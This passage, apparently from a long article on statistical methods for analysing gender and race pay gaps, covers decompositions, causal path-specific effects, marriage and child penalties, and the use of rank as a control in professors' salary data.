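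Contributions can also have opposite signs, with one attribute widening a gap while another narrows it. *Gender gap in the desired wages* (2025) applies a generalised version of the method to the wages that men and women hope to earn. The occupations they sought accounted for 19.8% of the gap, while age narrowed it. If the men had had the women's age distribution, their desired wages would have been higher and the gap wider.

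### Adding attributes one at a time

Many published analyses add attributes to a regression one by one and report how far the gap shrinks at each step, instead of decomposing the gap. If the attributes are correlated, the shrinkage at each step depends on the order in which they are added.

Suppose pay rises by $4,000 with each year of schooling and by $6,000 with each step on a scale of occupations. Men average one more year of schooling and one more step than women, and gender has no other influence on pay, so the raw gap is $10,000. Among people of the same sex, an extra year of schooling goes with half a step more in occupation, and an extra step goes with half a year more of schooling.

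If the analyst adds schooling first, its coefficient is $7,000 because it includes half of the $6,000 that belongs to an occupational step. The gap falls to $3,000, and adding occupation removes the rest. If the analyst adds occupation first, its coefficient is $8,000, and schooling accounts for the remaining $2,000 of the gap.

| | Schooling added first | Occupation added first | Gelbach's method |
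|---|---|---|---|
| Credit to schooling | $7,000 | $2,000 | $4,000 |
| Credit to occupation | $3,000 | $8,000 | $6,000 |
| Total | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

The economist Jonah Gelbach (2016), in *When Do Covariates Matter?*, removes the dependence on order by taking every coefficient from the full regression, the one with all attributes in it. The steps are short:

1. Regress pay on gender and all the attributes together, and keep each attribute's coefficient.
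2. Regress each attribute on gender alone, which gives the difference between men's and women's averages.
3. Multiply the two numbers for each attribute.

The products add up exactly to the difference between the raw gap and the gap that remains in the full regression. Gelbach also shows that the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition is a special case of this method.

*How much do Covariates Matter?*, a worked example in the documentation of the statistics package PyFixest, uses 4,165 wage records from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics for 1976 to 1982. Men's wages are 0.474 higher than women's on a logarithmic scale, or about 61%. Controlling for education, experience, occupation, industry, year and ethnicity reduces the gap to 0.410. Adding ethnicity to the regression first reduces the gap by 0.038, while adding it last reduces it by 0.022. Gelbach's method attributes 0.023 of the total reduction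 to ethnicity, 0.039 to experience, 0.018 to industry, minus 0.016 to occupation and almost nothing to education. The example leaves out marital status, although the data include it.

Gelbach's method gives a unique answer, but not necessarily a causal one. In the schooling example, suppose schooling helps people into better occupations. If women had the men's schooling, they would gain $4,000 directly and another $3,000 from moving up half an occupational step, so $7,000 of the gap passes through schooling, as in the "schooling first" column. The full regression attributes the $3,000 to occupation because occupation comes later on the path. If people instead chose an occupation and then studied for it, the "occupation first" column would be right. An analyst who knows the causal order therefore has a reason to prefer one column. Otherwise, Gelbach's method is a way to avoid choosing an order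 by accident.

### Following a single path

Path-specific effects measure how much of gender's influence on income passes through particular paths in a causal graph, which makes the causal order explicit. The method sets gender to "man" along the chosen paths and "woman" along all the others, then compares the resulting income with what it would be if gender were "woman" along every path. A direct effect is the special case in which the only chosen path is the arrow from gender to income.

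Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, define discrimination as an effect along paths that someone has judged unacceptable. In their example of an agency hiring construction workers, gender is allowed to influence the decision through a strength test, but not directly or through the applicant's number of children. The direct effect alone can't capture this distinction because only one of the two indirect paths is acceptable.

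For Adult, they rule out the direct path and every path that starts from gender through marital status, including the one on which marriage affects schooling or work and these affect income. Write m for marital status, l for education, r for the job attributes (occupation, weekly hours and type of employer) and c for age and nationality. The share of high incomes in the mixed world is then

Σ P(high | man, m, l, r, c) × P(r | woman, m, l, c) × P(l | woman, m, c) × P(m | man, c) × P(c)

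with the sum running over all values of m, l, r and c. The word "man" appears in the factors for income and marriage, where the ruled-out paths leave gender. The factors for education and job say "woman".

Nabi and Shpitser estimate that a woman's odds of a high income would be 3.16 times as high if her sex were changed to male and her marital status to what it would have been had she been a man. Applying that ratio to the odds for women, 11% of whom have high incomes, raises their share to roughly 28%, close to the men's 30%. On this graph, nearly the whole gap runs along the two ruled-out routes, the direct one from sex to income and the one through marital status. However, the income label adds spouses' incomes together, so the result is weak evidence about employers.

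They then trained a model constrained to keep this odds ratio between 0.95 and 1.05, where 1 means no effect. Accuracy fell from 82% to 72%. Deleting the gender column instead kept accuracy at 82% but didn't remove the effect, because marital status still carried it.

Much of the ten-point loss in accuracy probably comes from the method rather than from the fairness constraint itself. The constrained model predicts from gender, age and nationality alone. It averages over marital status, education and job, because new people's records come from data to which the constraint has not been applied, and the researchers did not want to use the parts that the constraint had altered. The model therefore ignores a person's actual education and occupation, which the researchers had allowed as routes for gender's influence. The constraint does not require accuracy as low as 72%. About 76% of the people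 in Adult have incomes at or below $50,000, so a model that predicts a low income for everybody would satisfy the constraint perfectly and be right about 76% of the time.

Data can't always determine the effect along a chosen path. *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019) describes one such case, known as the "recanting witness". Suppose an analyst wants to measure the effect of gender on income that passes directly through marriage, excluding the effect that passes through marriage and then occupation. Marriage would have to take the value it has for a man on one path and the value it has for a woman on the other, in the same person at the same time. No dataset contains such people, so the effect can't be calculated without further assumptions.

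Hidden common causes create a similar problem. The graph that Nabi and Shpitser use for Adult allows an unmeasured attribute to influence both marriage and income. That normally rules out a separate estimate of the direct effect, but researchers can still estimate the joint effect of the direct path and the paths through marriage. The 3.16 is an estimate of this joint effect.

### Gaps that no causal path carries

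Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, add a spurious part to the direct and indirect parts of the raw gap. They sort the attributes into confounders, which are correlated with gender but not caused by it, and mediators, which carry the indirect part. The spurious part is the raw gap minus the total effect. Attributes within each set can influence each other in any way, so the analyst only has to sort them and doesn't have to draw every causal arrow between them.

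Several later papers apply the framework to US government employees in the 2018 American Community Survey, with age, race and nationality as confounders and family status, education and work attributes as mediators. *Mind the Gap* (2024) finds a strong direct effect and an indirect effect, both favouring men, and a spurious effect indistinguishable from zero. In *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023), the indirect effect in the recorded outcomes is again different from zero. One would expect a spurious effect near zero for gender, since men and women are born to the same kinds of families in the same places, but it would be more surprising for race.

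On the same data, *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) reports a smaller loss of accuracy from blocking paths. Removing the direct and indirect effects from salary predictions substantially reduced the difference between men and women, with only a small rise in prediction error. Removing the direct effect gave the largest reduction for each unit of lost accuracy. The size of the loss evidently depends on the method and the data as much as on the path.

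*Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) gives the most recent figures for Adult. It describes a tool that computes these effects and has a language model write up the results. In one analysis, education is a confounder and weekly hours are a mediator. The gap is about 19 points, of which the direct effect makes up about 16. In the other, household relationship and native country are confounders, and hours and occupation are mediators. The gap is 17.4 points, of which the spurious part makes up 16.8 (97%), almost all of it from household relationship. The total effect is half a point, and the direct effect slightly favours women.

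Berarducci and colleagues conclude from the second analysis that there is no substantial discrimination and that the gap is mainly an artefact of confounding. The graph doesn't support that conclusion. The relationship column has the values "husband" and "wife", which depend on a person's gender, so it makes little sense as a confounder. The 17.6 points in the invented table are an indirect effect if marital status is a mediator, but an analyst who calls it a confounder would count all of them as spurious.

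The label could be partly right, because Adult's filter removed most of the wives, and such a filter can make gender and marital status correlate without either causing the other. That correlation would result from how the file was made, and would not be evidence that employers don't discriminate. An estimate that holds relationship fixed also has practically no women to compare with the husbands and no men to compare with the wives, who together make up 45% of the original Adult file.

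### What the methods take for granted

All the causal readings above require a correct graph, or at least a correct division of the attributes into confounders and mediators. They also require the table to include every important common cause, including any that affects both a mediator and income, as health may affect both marriage and income. Each comparison also requires either men and women who share the same values of the attributes held fixed, or a regression that extrapolates correctly to cases the data don't contain.

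Which people end up in the dataset also matters. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) concludes that, because of this selection, the Adult experiments by Nabi and Shpitser, and similar ones by Silvia Chiappa, violate the conditions that guarantee the data can determine their path-specific effects. The estimates may still be close to the truth, but the method doesn't ensure it.

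When a hidden cause prevents an effect from being estimated, some researchers have deleted arrows from the graph until they can calculate it. Nabi and Shpitser call this "redefining success", since the altered graph no longer matches what the analyst believes about the world. They suggest measuring the hidden cause or a proxy for it, or computing upper and lower bounds on the effect. Another option is to estimate the combined effect of a larger set of paths, if the data can determine it. This combined effect limits the effect of interest only if all the paths push in the same direction, because otherwise they may cancel.

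Salimi and colleagues argue that a null result from HypDB is safer than a positive one. If the gap disappears when the software holds its chosen attributes fixed, those attributes account for it, even if the search picked up a few that don't belong. If a gap remains, the search may have missed a relevant attribute. This reasoning suits flight delays, where the analyst wants to know whether a difference between airlines is an illusion, but it is a poor guide to discrimination, because the attributes that make a gap disappear may be how an employer discriminates.

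Suppose a chain of shops pays managers $60,000 and cashiers $30,000 regardless of sex, but promotes 30 of its 100 men and only 10 of 100 equally qualified women. Men then average $39,000 and women $33,000. Oaxaca-Blinder and Gelbach's method would both attribute the full $6,000 gap to occupation, and HypDB's direct effect would be zero because men and women in the same job earn the same. These results are all arithmetically correct, even though the company discriminates in its promotions.

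A direct effect can also be zero because unequal treatment averages out. In another version of the invented table, 35% of married women and 20% of unmarried women have high incomes, against 45% and 5% of the men. Pearl's direct effect weights these differences by the men's marriage rate:

0.60 × (0.35 − 0.45) + 0.40 × (0.20 − 0.05) = 0

Married women are ten points behind married men. The summary figure hides this difference, but reporting the gap separately for each marital status would show it.

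Hidden causes can do the same. If an employer keeps only exceptionally able women and pays them the same as average men, a table without a measure of ability shows no gap, although a man with those women's ability would earn more. Jann notes that researchers often make the opposite error, treating the unexplained part of a gap as a measure of discrimination when it also includes the effect of every unrecorded relevant attribute. HypDB's one point on Adult could therefore conceal a large amount of discrimination or reflect none.

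## What marital status and education stand for in income data

HypDB ranked marital status and education above every other attribute in Adult, but a ranking can't show why married people or graduates earn more. Adult is also poorly suited to finding out, because its label combines spouses' incomes. Labour economists have studied both questions with records of individual pay, some of which follow the same people for decades.

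In income data, married men earn more than other groups, especially if they are white. The St. Louis Fed's *Observing the Earnings Gap through Marital Status, Race and Gender* (2019) uses the 2016 American Community Survey to compare employed people aged 20 to 64 with at least a high school diploma. Average annual earnings peaked at about $90,000 for married white men and $62,000 for married Black men, who earned only slightly more than the remaining groups. Married white men worked slightly longer hours than the other groups, but most of their lead came from higher hourly pay. Never-married men and women had similar hourly earnings.

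Marriage may raise men's pay, or men with good prospects may marry more often. Husbands may work longer hours, and mothers, most of whom are married, may lose earnings when they have children. Any unfairness would have a different source in each case.

### Whether marriage raises men's pay

American husbands earned 25 to 30% more per hour than unmarried men in data from the 1970s to the 1990s, a difference economists call the marriage premium. One explanation is specialisation, in which wives take over the housework and husbands invest in their careers. New skills take time to pay off, so husbands' wages should then grow faster after the wedding. Other theories predict an immediate jump, because men settle down when they marry or because employers favour husbands. If the cause is selection, meaning that men with higher wages are more likely to marry, future husbands should already earn more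 before the wedding.

Ludwig and Brüderl (2018), in *Is There a Male Marital Wage Premium?*, tested these predictions on 4,287 American men whom a national survey had followed from 1979 to 2012. All the men were single when first observed, and about 69% of them married during the study. The most flexible model was, in simplified form,

ln(wage) = aᵢ + bᵢ × experience + β × married

where aᵢ is the man's own starting level, bᵢ is his own rate of wage growth, and β is the effect of marriage. The full model also includes experience squared, schooling, time with the employer and number of children.

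| What the model allows for | Estimated marriage premium |
|---|---|
| Measured differences between men only | 17.7% |
| Each man's own wage level | 8.3% |
| Also faster average growth among men who marry | 4.3% |
| Each man's own wage level and growth | 0.5% |

The last figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the year before their weddings, future husbands already earned 8.5% more than men who never married. Earlier researchers had mostly stopped at the second row and treated the remaining 8% or so as an effect of marriage. Ludwig and Brüderl conclude that men whose careers are advancing quickly are more likely to marry, and that marrying does not raise their earnings.

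McConnell and Valladares-Esteban (2025), in *On the Marriage Wage Premium*, used Current Population Survey data for 1977 to 2018 and reached the opposite conclusion. They needed something that changes a person's chance of being married without otherwise affecting pay. They chose local custom, measured for each person as the share of married people among those 6 to 15 years older with the same sex, state, college status and parental status. Using only the differences in marriage that this share predicts, they found a sizeable premium for men in every period, declining slightly over time.

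Height was used to check the method, since marriage can't change a man's height. Taller men marry more often, so an ordinary regression shows a false effect of marriage on height, but this method correctly showed none. This is reassuring, though the method could still be wrong about pay. A community where most people marry may also expect all its men to be breadwinners, and that expectation could raise bachelors' pay too.

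Ludwig and Brüderl's model gives each man his own wage growth rate, so it could miss some of the true effect of marriage if men work harder because they are about to marry. In a larger and less restricted sample, they found a marriage premium of 2.8%, but it fell below 2% and was no longer statistically significant in two further checks. The evidence for selection still looks stronger, because the men who married already had faster wage growth before their weddings, but economists have not settled the question.

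If selection is the whole explanation, the higher pay of married men does not show that single men were treated unfairly, and more marriages would not close the gap between men and women. Controlling for marital status would also mislead, because it would compare husbands whose earning prospects had helped them marry with wives for whom earnings had mattered less. If specialisation raises husbands' pay, the inequality begins with the division of work at home. Employers would be directly responsible for the unfairness only if they favoured married men, and McConnell and Valladares-Esteban found no sign in a companion study that employers favour or penalise married workers.

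### Longer hours for husbands, shorter hours for wives

Married men work more hours than men who have never married, and part of the difference appears around the time of the wedding. Men who have just had good luck at work may be more likely to marry, or marriage may lead men to work more. *Marriage and Work Among Prime-Age Men* (Blandin, Jones and Yang, 2023) separates these explanations using a model of how men's work and marriages develop over their lives. In the model, marriage raises men's hours substantially, and the decline of marriage accounts for about half of the recent fall in prime-age men's hours. How much of the difference the model attributes to luck or to marriage depends on its assumptions, so this evidence is less direct than a before-and-after comparison.

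Longer hours raise annual income even if hourly pay stays the same. They may also raise hourly pay, if people who work more hours gain skills and promotions faster. McConnell and Valladares-Esteban think this accounts for most of the premium they find among men. Holding hours fixed therefore removes the extra income from the hours themselves but not any resulting rise in hourly pay.

Wives often work fewer hours after marriage, even before they have children. The Jerusalem Post's *Study finds women's income drops 20 percent after marriage, even without children* reports on a German study that used pension insurance records. Women's earnings fell by 20% after marriage, mainly because they worked fewer hours, while men's did not change. About one in ten women stopped working altogether. The researchers attribute a quarter of the fall to German tax law, which taxes spouses as if each had earned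 half of their joint income and so raises the tax rate on any income the lower earner adds. The rest may reflect what couples want or what others expect of wives.

An employer who pays the same hourly rate no matter how long someone works would not cause a gap of this kind, though tax law or social pressure might. Paying disproportionately more for very long hours would widen the gap, and whether that is unfair depends on whether the job needs those hours.

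### What mothers lose after a first birth

The clearest evidence on how family life affects women's pay concerns children. Kleven, Landais and Sogaard (2018) compared Danish mothers and fathers before and after their first child, using data for 1980 to 2013. Their earnings moved in parallel until the birth, then diverged sharply and did not converge again. In the long run, having children left women's earnings about 20% behind men's, a gap economists call the child penalty. Leaving work, working shorter hours and earning less per hour contributed about equally. The Adult dataset excludes people who do not work, so it omits the losses of mothers who left their jobs.

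Kleven (2022), in *The Geography of Child Penalties and Gender Norms*, applies the same method to the United States. For each sex separately, a regression estimates how earnings in each year around the birth differ from those two years before it, after allowing for age and calendar year. Writing α_t for that difference in year t,

P_t = α_t / (average earnings predicted for year t without children)

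child penalty = average of (P_t for men − P_t for women) after the birth, minus the same average before it

Measuring how having a child affects earnings normally requires data that follow people over time. Kleven developed a method that works with surveys that interview people only once. It matches each new parent to childless people of the same sex, education, marital status, race and state who were surveyed, for example, three years earlier, when they were three years younger than the parent is now. These matches stand in for the parent's own past. With this method, the estimated earnings penalty was 33%, compared with 36% in surveys that followed people over time.

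The earnings penalty for American mothers was 70% in the 1970s and 31% in the 2010s. Almost all of the decline came before the mid-1990s, so the Adult dataset dates from the end of that decline. In the pooled data, the penalty ranges from 21% in Vermont to 61% in Utah. Motherhood penalties account for about half of the earnings gap between mothers and fathers, and for 80 to 100% of the employment gap, depending on the measure.

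A possible objection is that women may choose to have children when they already expect their careers to slow down. Kleven cites several studies that avoid this problem by using chance events, such as whether fertility treatment succeeds or a contraceptive coil fails, and these broadly support the method. Plausibly Exogenous' blog post *The motherhood penalty isn’t as large as we think* disputes the size of the published estimates, which it reports as ranging from 21% in Denmark to 61% in Germany across six countries.

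Kleven found no change in men's earnings at the birth of a first child. But Goldin, Kerr and Olivetti (2025), who followed Americans born from 1957 to 1964 into their mid-fifties, report that fathers' advantage grows with age while mothers' initial loss shrinks somewhat, so the gap between fathers and mothers stays large after the children have grown up. The findings may be compatible, because Kleven's American estimates stop ten years after the birth. Selection may also explain part of the fathers' advantage in the longer comparison, if men with better prospects are more likely to become fathers.

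The penalty probably has sources besides employers. Among women who had moved away from their birth state, the employment penalty was about 6 points larger for every 10 points it was larger in the birth state. Kleven takes this as evidence that women carry expectations from childhood with them. Women without a college education did not have larger long-run penalties than graduates, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that couples simply keep the higher earner at work. Employers may still contribute. Danish mothers moved to more family-friendly firms and accepted lower pay, but how free that choice was depends partly on what their previous employers offered.

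### Marital status as a stand-in for parenthood

The Adult dataset has no column for children. The value "own-child" in its relationship column means that the person is the child of someone in the household, not that the person has a child. Marital status carries much of the information that a parenthood column would, because most parents are married and most childless people are not. The lecture slides *Zeuthen Lecture 2 Geography* give the averages for American surveys going back to 1968.

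| | Fathers | Childless men | Mothers | Childless women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Married | 87% | 25% | 72% | 34% |
| Employed | 89% | 79% | 71% | 80% |
| Average earnings | $54,001 | $28,650 | $24,136 | $24,943 |

Fathers earn nearly twice as much as childless men, partly because they are older. Mothers and childless women earn almost the same, but Kleven's results imply that mothers would have earned more than childless women if they had stayed childless. The child penalty roughly cancels out this advantage, so an analyst with only one year of data would see neither.

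Marital status also affects how much mothers' earnings fall after they have a child. From five to ten years after the birth, married American mothers lose 34% of their earnings and single mothers 20%. In Denmark, single mothers lose more than married mothers. Kleven's explanation is that American single mothers have no spouse's income and little state support, so they can't afford to work less.

The lack of a column for children affects the causal methods too. If a couple marry and then have a child, parenthood lies on the path from marriage to pay, and a causal estimate for marriage should include the effects of parenthood. If they marry because a child is on the way, parenthood is a confounder. Adult doesn't record the order of events, so it can't be used to determine how much of the "marriage" effect is due to children.

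### What one average for both sexes hides

Marriage can predict high pay for men but not for women because selection and longer hours both raise husbands' average pay, while shorter hours and the child penalty offset any advantage wives have in education or ability. McConnell and Valladares-Esteban estimate that marriage lowered women's hourly wages until the mid-1980s, had almost no effect for the next twenty years, and has raised them since the mid-2000s. They attribute the recent premium to husbands' incomes, which let wives wait for better job offers. Adult dates from the period when marriage had almost no effect on women's wages, but its joint incomes obscure the difference between men and women.

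A regression with a single coefficient for marriage can't show how the gap between men and women differs by marital status, even if the incomes are correct. For example, a firm might have equal numbers of single men, married men, single women and married women, with married men averaging $60,000 and everyone else averaging $40,000. The regression would estimate that men earn $10,000 more than women and that married people earn $10,000 more than single people, although the gap between men and women is $20,000 among married people and zero among single people.

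This firm's entire pay gap is between married men and married women. In an Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, marital status would still explain none of it, because men and women there marry at the same rate.

The effects of parenthood and marriage on earnings also differ by race. White mothers lose 36% of their earnings in the long run and Black mothers 20%. Single motherhood is more common among Black women, but Kleven calculates that this explains only part of the difference. The marriage premium in the St. Louis Fed's hourly figures also goes almost entirely to white men, so an average effect of marriage for the whole population describes Black workers badly.

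### How education changed sides

Education used to widen the pay gap in the United States and now narrows it. In Adult's training set, about 26% of men and 22% of women have at least a bachelor's degree. Some of that difference may come from the wives missing from the data, but men in the workforce did have more schooling than women in earlier decades. According to a lecture by the economist Francine Blau, women's gains in education account for 14% of the narrowing of the wage gap between 1980 and 2010.

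By 2010, employed women had overtaken men. Our World in Data's *Decomposition of the gender wage gap, 2010* gives the shares that Blau and Lawrence Kahn published in 2017, in the study that left out marital status:

| Attribute | Share of the 2010 gap |
|---|---|
| Occupation | 32.9% |
| Industry | 17.6% |
| Experience | 14.1% |
| Race | 4.3% |
| Region | 0.3% |
| Union membership | −1.3% |
| Education | −5.9% |
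| Unexplained | 38.0% |

The minus sign on education means the gap would have been wider if women had had only as much schooling as men. These figures are sixteen years old, and women still lead in education.

Among full-time employees aged 25 and over in 2025, 53% of women and 43% of men had at least a bachelor's degree, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Usual Weekly Earnings of Wage and Salary Workers* (2026).

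| Highest qualification, 2025 | Men's median weekly pay | Women's median weekly pay | Women's pay as a share of men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| No high school diploma | $813 | $675 | 83% |
| High school | $1,078 | $824 | 76% |
| Some college or associate degree | $1,240 | $962 | 78% |
| Bachelor's degree | $1,833 | $1,393 | 76% |
| Advanced degree | $2,298 | $1,737 | 76% |
| **All aged 25 and over** | **$1,395** | **$1,143** | **82%** |

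At four of the five education levels, women's pay is a smaller share of men's than it is overall, because women are more likely than men to be at the better-paid levels. In a rough calculation that averages the medians, weighted by how many people are at each level, women earn 82% of what men earn. If women had the men's mix of qualifications, that figure would be 77%. Adding education to a regression on current data should therefore widen the gap, while it would usually narrow it in data from the same period as Adult.

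The Census Bureau's *Income in the United States*, which compares people who work full time all year, reported that the overall ratio of women's to men's pay fell from 82.7% in 2023 to 80.9% in 2024. ABC News' *US household income top pre-pandemic levels for the 1st time* (2026) gives the Census figure for 2025 as nearly 84%, after women's pay rose by 3.2% and men's fell slightly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which uses weekly pay, reported 83.4% for the third quarter of 2026. Because the Census ratio fell one year and rose the next, any one of these figures is weak evidence of a trend.

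### Equal degrees with unequal pay

Median pay for people with a bachelor's degree is higher than for high school graduates by 70% among men and 69% among women. Women gain about as much as men in percentage terms, but fewer dollars because they start from lower pay. Among people with advanced degrees, the gap between men and women is wider for the highest earners than for the lowest. The best-paid tenth of men earned at least $4,949 a week and the best-paid tenth of women at least $3,510, or 71% as much. At the tenth percentile, women earned 83% as much as men.

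Part of the difference comes from what people study. American women receive most of the degrees in teaching and nursing but a minority of those in engineering and computer science, which usually pay more. Adult's education column records only the level, so an engineer and a primary school teacher can have the same entry. Suppose engineers earn $80,000 and teachers $50,000 regardless of sex, and 60% of male graduates and 20% of female graduates are engineers, while the rest are teachers. Male graduates would average $68,000 and female graduates $56,000. A table with only the level of education would show a $12,000 gap between men and women with the same level, even though men and women in the same field earn the same.

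If girls freely prefer lower-paid subjects, the gap in this example involves no unfair treatment. If teachers or universities steer them away from engineering, the unfairness happens years before an employer sees them. Employers may also contribute, for instance if women avoid engineering because they expect poor treatment in the job. Adding a column for field of study would reduce the unexplained part of the gap in all of these cases, so an analyst can't tell from the reduction alone which is true.

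### Schooling and the pay gap between Black and white workers

Education narrows the current pay gap between men and women but widens the one between Black and white workers. In the 2025 figures for full-time workers aged 25 and over, 47% of white workers and 39% of Black workers had at least a bachelor's degree. Black workers' median pay was $1,018 a week, 78% of the $1,306 median for white workers. Most people finish their schooling before they start full-time work, so most of this difference in degrees arose before they entered the labour market.

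Americans in the Adult dataset who were over 50 in 1994 had started school before the Supreme Court ruled against segregated public schools in 1954. Many Southern districts stayed segregated for more than a decade after that, and the schools for Black children generally had less money. Two workers with the same diploma may therefore have had very different schooling, which the education column doesn't record.

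If Black workers had white workers' mix of qualifications but kept their own median pay at each level, today's gap between the two groups would shrink by only about 14%, based on the same rough averages as for women. The figure is 17% if the calculation uses white workers' medians instead. Among people whose highest qualification is a bachelor's degree, Black workers earn 83% of what white workers earn.

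An employer who paid all graduates alike, and all non-graduates alike, would still reproduce the part of the gap that comes from schooling. The unfairness in that part began in schools and family circumstances, and comparing pay within each qualification would correctly show no unequal pay by this employer. This does not mean the whole gap is fair, because the larger part remains among people with equal qualifications. That part may come from employers, differences in field or school quality, or other factors missing from the table.

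Schooling does not explain the pay gap between Black women and white men. In the 2025 data, 44% of Black women have at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 42% of white men, yet their median pay is 68% of white men's. Holding the level of education fixed would barely change that gap and could slightly widen it.

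## Rank and years of service in salary comparisons

Rank is harder to handle than education or marital status, because the employer who sets people's pay usually also decides their rank. If biased promotion has kept women in the lower ranks, an analyst who compares men and women of equal rank misses part of the unfairness under study. Lawyers and economists call such a control a tainted variable. Much of the argument about it concerns universities, which mostly use the same few ranks and, if public, often have to publish salaries.

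### The Salaries dataset

The Salaries dataset, which comes with a package for the statistics language R, lists 397 professors at a US college in the 2008–09 academic year. It gives each professor's salary, sex, rank, years since the PhD, years of service and discipline, which is recorded only as theoretical or applied. Men average $115,090 and women $101,002, a raw gap of $14,088, or 12% of the men's average. Much of this gap comes from differences in rank between the men and the women.

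| Rank | Men | Men's average | Women | Women's average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant professor | 56 | $81,311 | 11 | $78,050 | $3,261 |
| Associate professor | 54 | $94,870 | 10 | $88,513 | $6,357 |
| Full professor | 248 | $127,121 | 18 | $121,968 | $5,153 |
| **All** | **358** | **$115,090** | **39** | **$101,002** | **$14,088** |

About 69% of the men are full professors, compared with 46% of the women. If the women had the men's mix of ranks but kept their own average pay at each rank, their overall average would be about $110,000, and the gap would shrink to about $5,000. Rank therefore accounts for nearly two thirds of the gap in an Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, and the share here is almost the same whether the calculation uses men's or women's pay.

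Campbell (2022), in *Equivalence testing for standardized effect sizes in linear regression*, fits a regression with all the other columns as controls. The gap falls to $4,783, with a p-value of 0.216, meaning that if there were no real difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in about 22% of samples. Many researchers would report finding no gap after controlling for rank and experience. Campbell objects that failing to detect a gap is different from having evidence that there is none, and uses an equivalence test to look for that evidence.

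An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out a gap as large as a chosen margin or larger, where the margin is the largest gap that the analyst would call negligible. The data do so at the 5% level if the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. Campbell uses a margin of 0.10 on a standardised scale and gets a p-value of 0.076, slightly above the 0.05 threshold. He concludes that there are too few data to support either an association between sex and salary or the lack of one. A Bayesian test was also inconclusive, favouring no gap by only 3.9 to 1.

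The margin of 0.10 on the standardised scale was generous. It corresponds to a gap of about $10,000 a year in this dataset because so few of the professors are women. Campbell also tests the raw gap against a margin of $5,000, and testing the adjusted gap against that margin would give a p-value of about 0.48. The 95% confidence interval for the adjusted gap runs from about $2,800 in women's favour to $12,400 in men's, so the college could be paying women much less than men of the same rank, or slightly more.

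### How biased promotion disappears from the comparison

Even a precise estimate from this regression would apply only to professors of equal rank. A hypothetical college might employ 100 men and 100 women with the same qualifications and experience. It might pay everyone at a given rank the same but promote men more readily.

| Rank | Salary | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant professor | $80,000 | 20 | 40 |
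| Associate professor | $95,000 | 20 | 25 |
| Full professor | $125,000 | 60 | 35 |
| **Average salary** | | **$110,000** | **$99,500** |

The raw gap is $10,500, but a regression that includes rank estimates the effect of gender as exactly zero, so the college could truthfully say that it gives equal pay for equal rank. Holding rank fixed hides the gap, just as holding occupation fixed hid the biased promotions in the invented chain of shops.

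A college with no bias in promotion could have the same table if it had hired most of its women ten years later than its men, because the women would then hold lower ranks. A researcher could use promotion records to tell the two colleges apart, but couldn't do so from the salaries alone.

### How equal pay within a rank can hide underpayment

Controlling for rank can also hide unequal pay within a rank. This happens when women need more ability than men to win promotion and the data omit ability, which also affects salary. Rank is then a collider, because gender and ability both affect it. Women are more able on average than men at the same rank, so if their average pay is equal, the college is underpaying the women.

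Another invented college has 100 men and 100 women, and in each group 40 are outstanding, 40 are solid and 20 are weak. The college makes outstanding and solid men full professors, but only outstanding women. Everyone else is an associate professor. The salary scale for full professors is $140,000 for outstanding people and $120,000 for solid ones. For associate professors, it is $105,000 for solid people and $90,000 for weak ones. The college pays men according to the scale and pays every woman $10,000 less.

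| Rank | People | Average salary | Average on the men's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full professors, men | 40 outstanding, 40 solid | $130,000 | $130,000 |
| Full professors, women | 40 outstanding | $130,000 | $140,000 |
| Associate professors, men | 20 weak | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Associate professors, women | 40 solid, 20 weak | $90,000 | $100,000 |

The higher bar keeps the solid women at associate professor, so the women in both ranks are stronger on average than the men. Men and women earn the same at each rank, so a regression that includes rank again shows no gap. Yet the college treats women unfairly in both promotion and pay, and women earn $16,000 less than men on average overall.

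The National Academies' *Reference Guide on Multiple Regression and Advanced Statistical Models* (2025), which US judges use, applies similar reasoning to a simpler case. If an expert can't measure skill but knows that the women are more skilled on average, the measured pay gap is a conservative estimate of discrimination. But if a college promoted women more easily than men, the women at each rank would be weaker on average, and fair pay would look like underpayment. In *The Interpretation of Regression Analysis Results in Sex and Race Discrimination Problems*, McCabe (1980) studied how such preferential selection affects salary regressions. An analyst who suspects hidden differences in ability has to know which group was held to the higher standard before correcting for them.

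### What years of service measure

In Campbell's regression, each year since the PhD is associated with $535 more in salary, and each year of service at the college with $490 less. A professor who stays at the college and keeps the same rank adds one year to both counts annually, so the two effects nearly cancel.

When two professors have the same rank, discipline and years since the PhD, the one with fewer years of service has usually worked somewhere else first. Colleges may have to pay more to attract people from outside than to keep the people they have, so the negative figure for years of service doesn't show that experience at the college lowers anyone's pay. Years of service and years since the PhD are also strongly correlated, since professors who finished their PhDs long ago have usually served longer. This makes their standard errors two to three times as large as they would be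 if each variable were unrelated to the other controls.

Career breaks make the comparison worse. Suppose a man and a woman both finished their PhDs 20 years ago, and he joined the college at once while she first spent four years at home with children. The regression predicts that she should earn $1,960 more than he does (4 × $490), because the data don't show whether she spent those years at home or working at another university. If the college pays them the same, she appears underpaid. Leaving out years of service removes this false premium but counts her four years at home as experience. Recording years actually worked would fix the measurement, but it would not settle how much less, if anything, a college should pay someone who took a break.

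Departures can hide a gap, because a salary file lists only current employees. If a college underpays half of its women by $10,000 and all of those women leave within five years, the file will show no gap among people with more than five years of service, because the only women left in that group are those the college didn't underpay.

A gap can also persist for decades among people who stay. If a college hires a man at $50,000 and a woman at $45,000 and gives both a 3% raise every year, after 20 years he will earn $90,306 and she will earn $81,275. The equal percentage raises will have widened the gap from $5,000 to $9,031. If the college now pays new male and female recruits equally, a regression that assumes the same gap at every length of service will average the gap among long-serving employees with the absence of one among recruits. The National Academies' guide suggests adding an interaction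 term, the product of gender and experience, which lets the gap vary with experience.

### The North Carolina study

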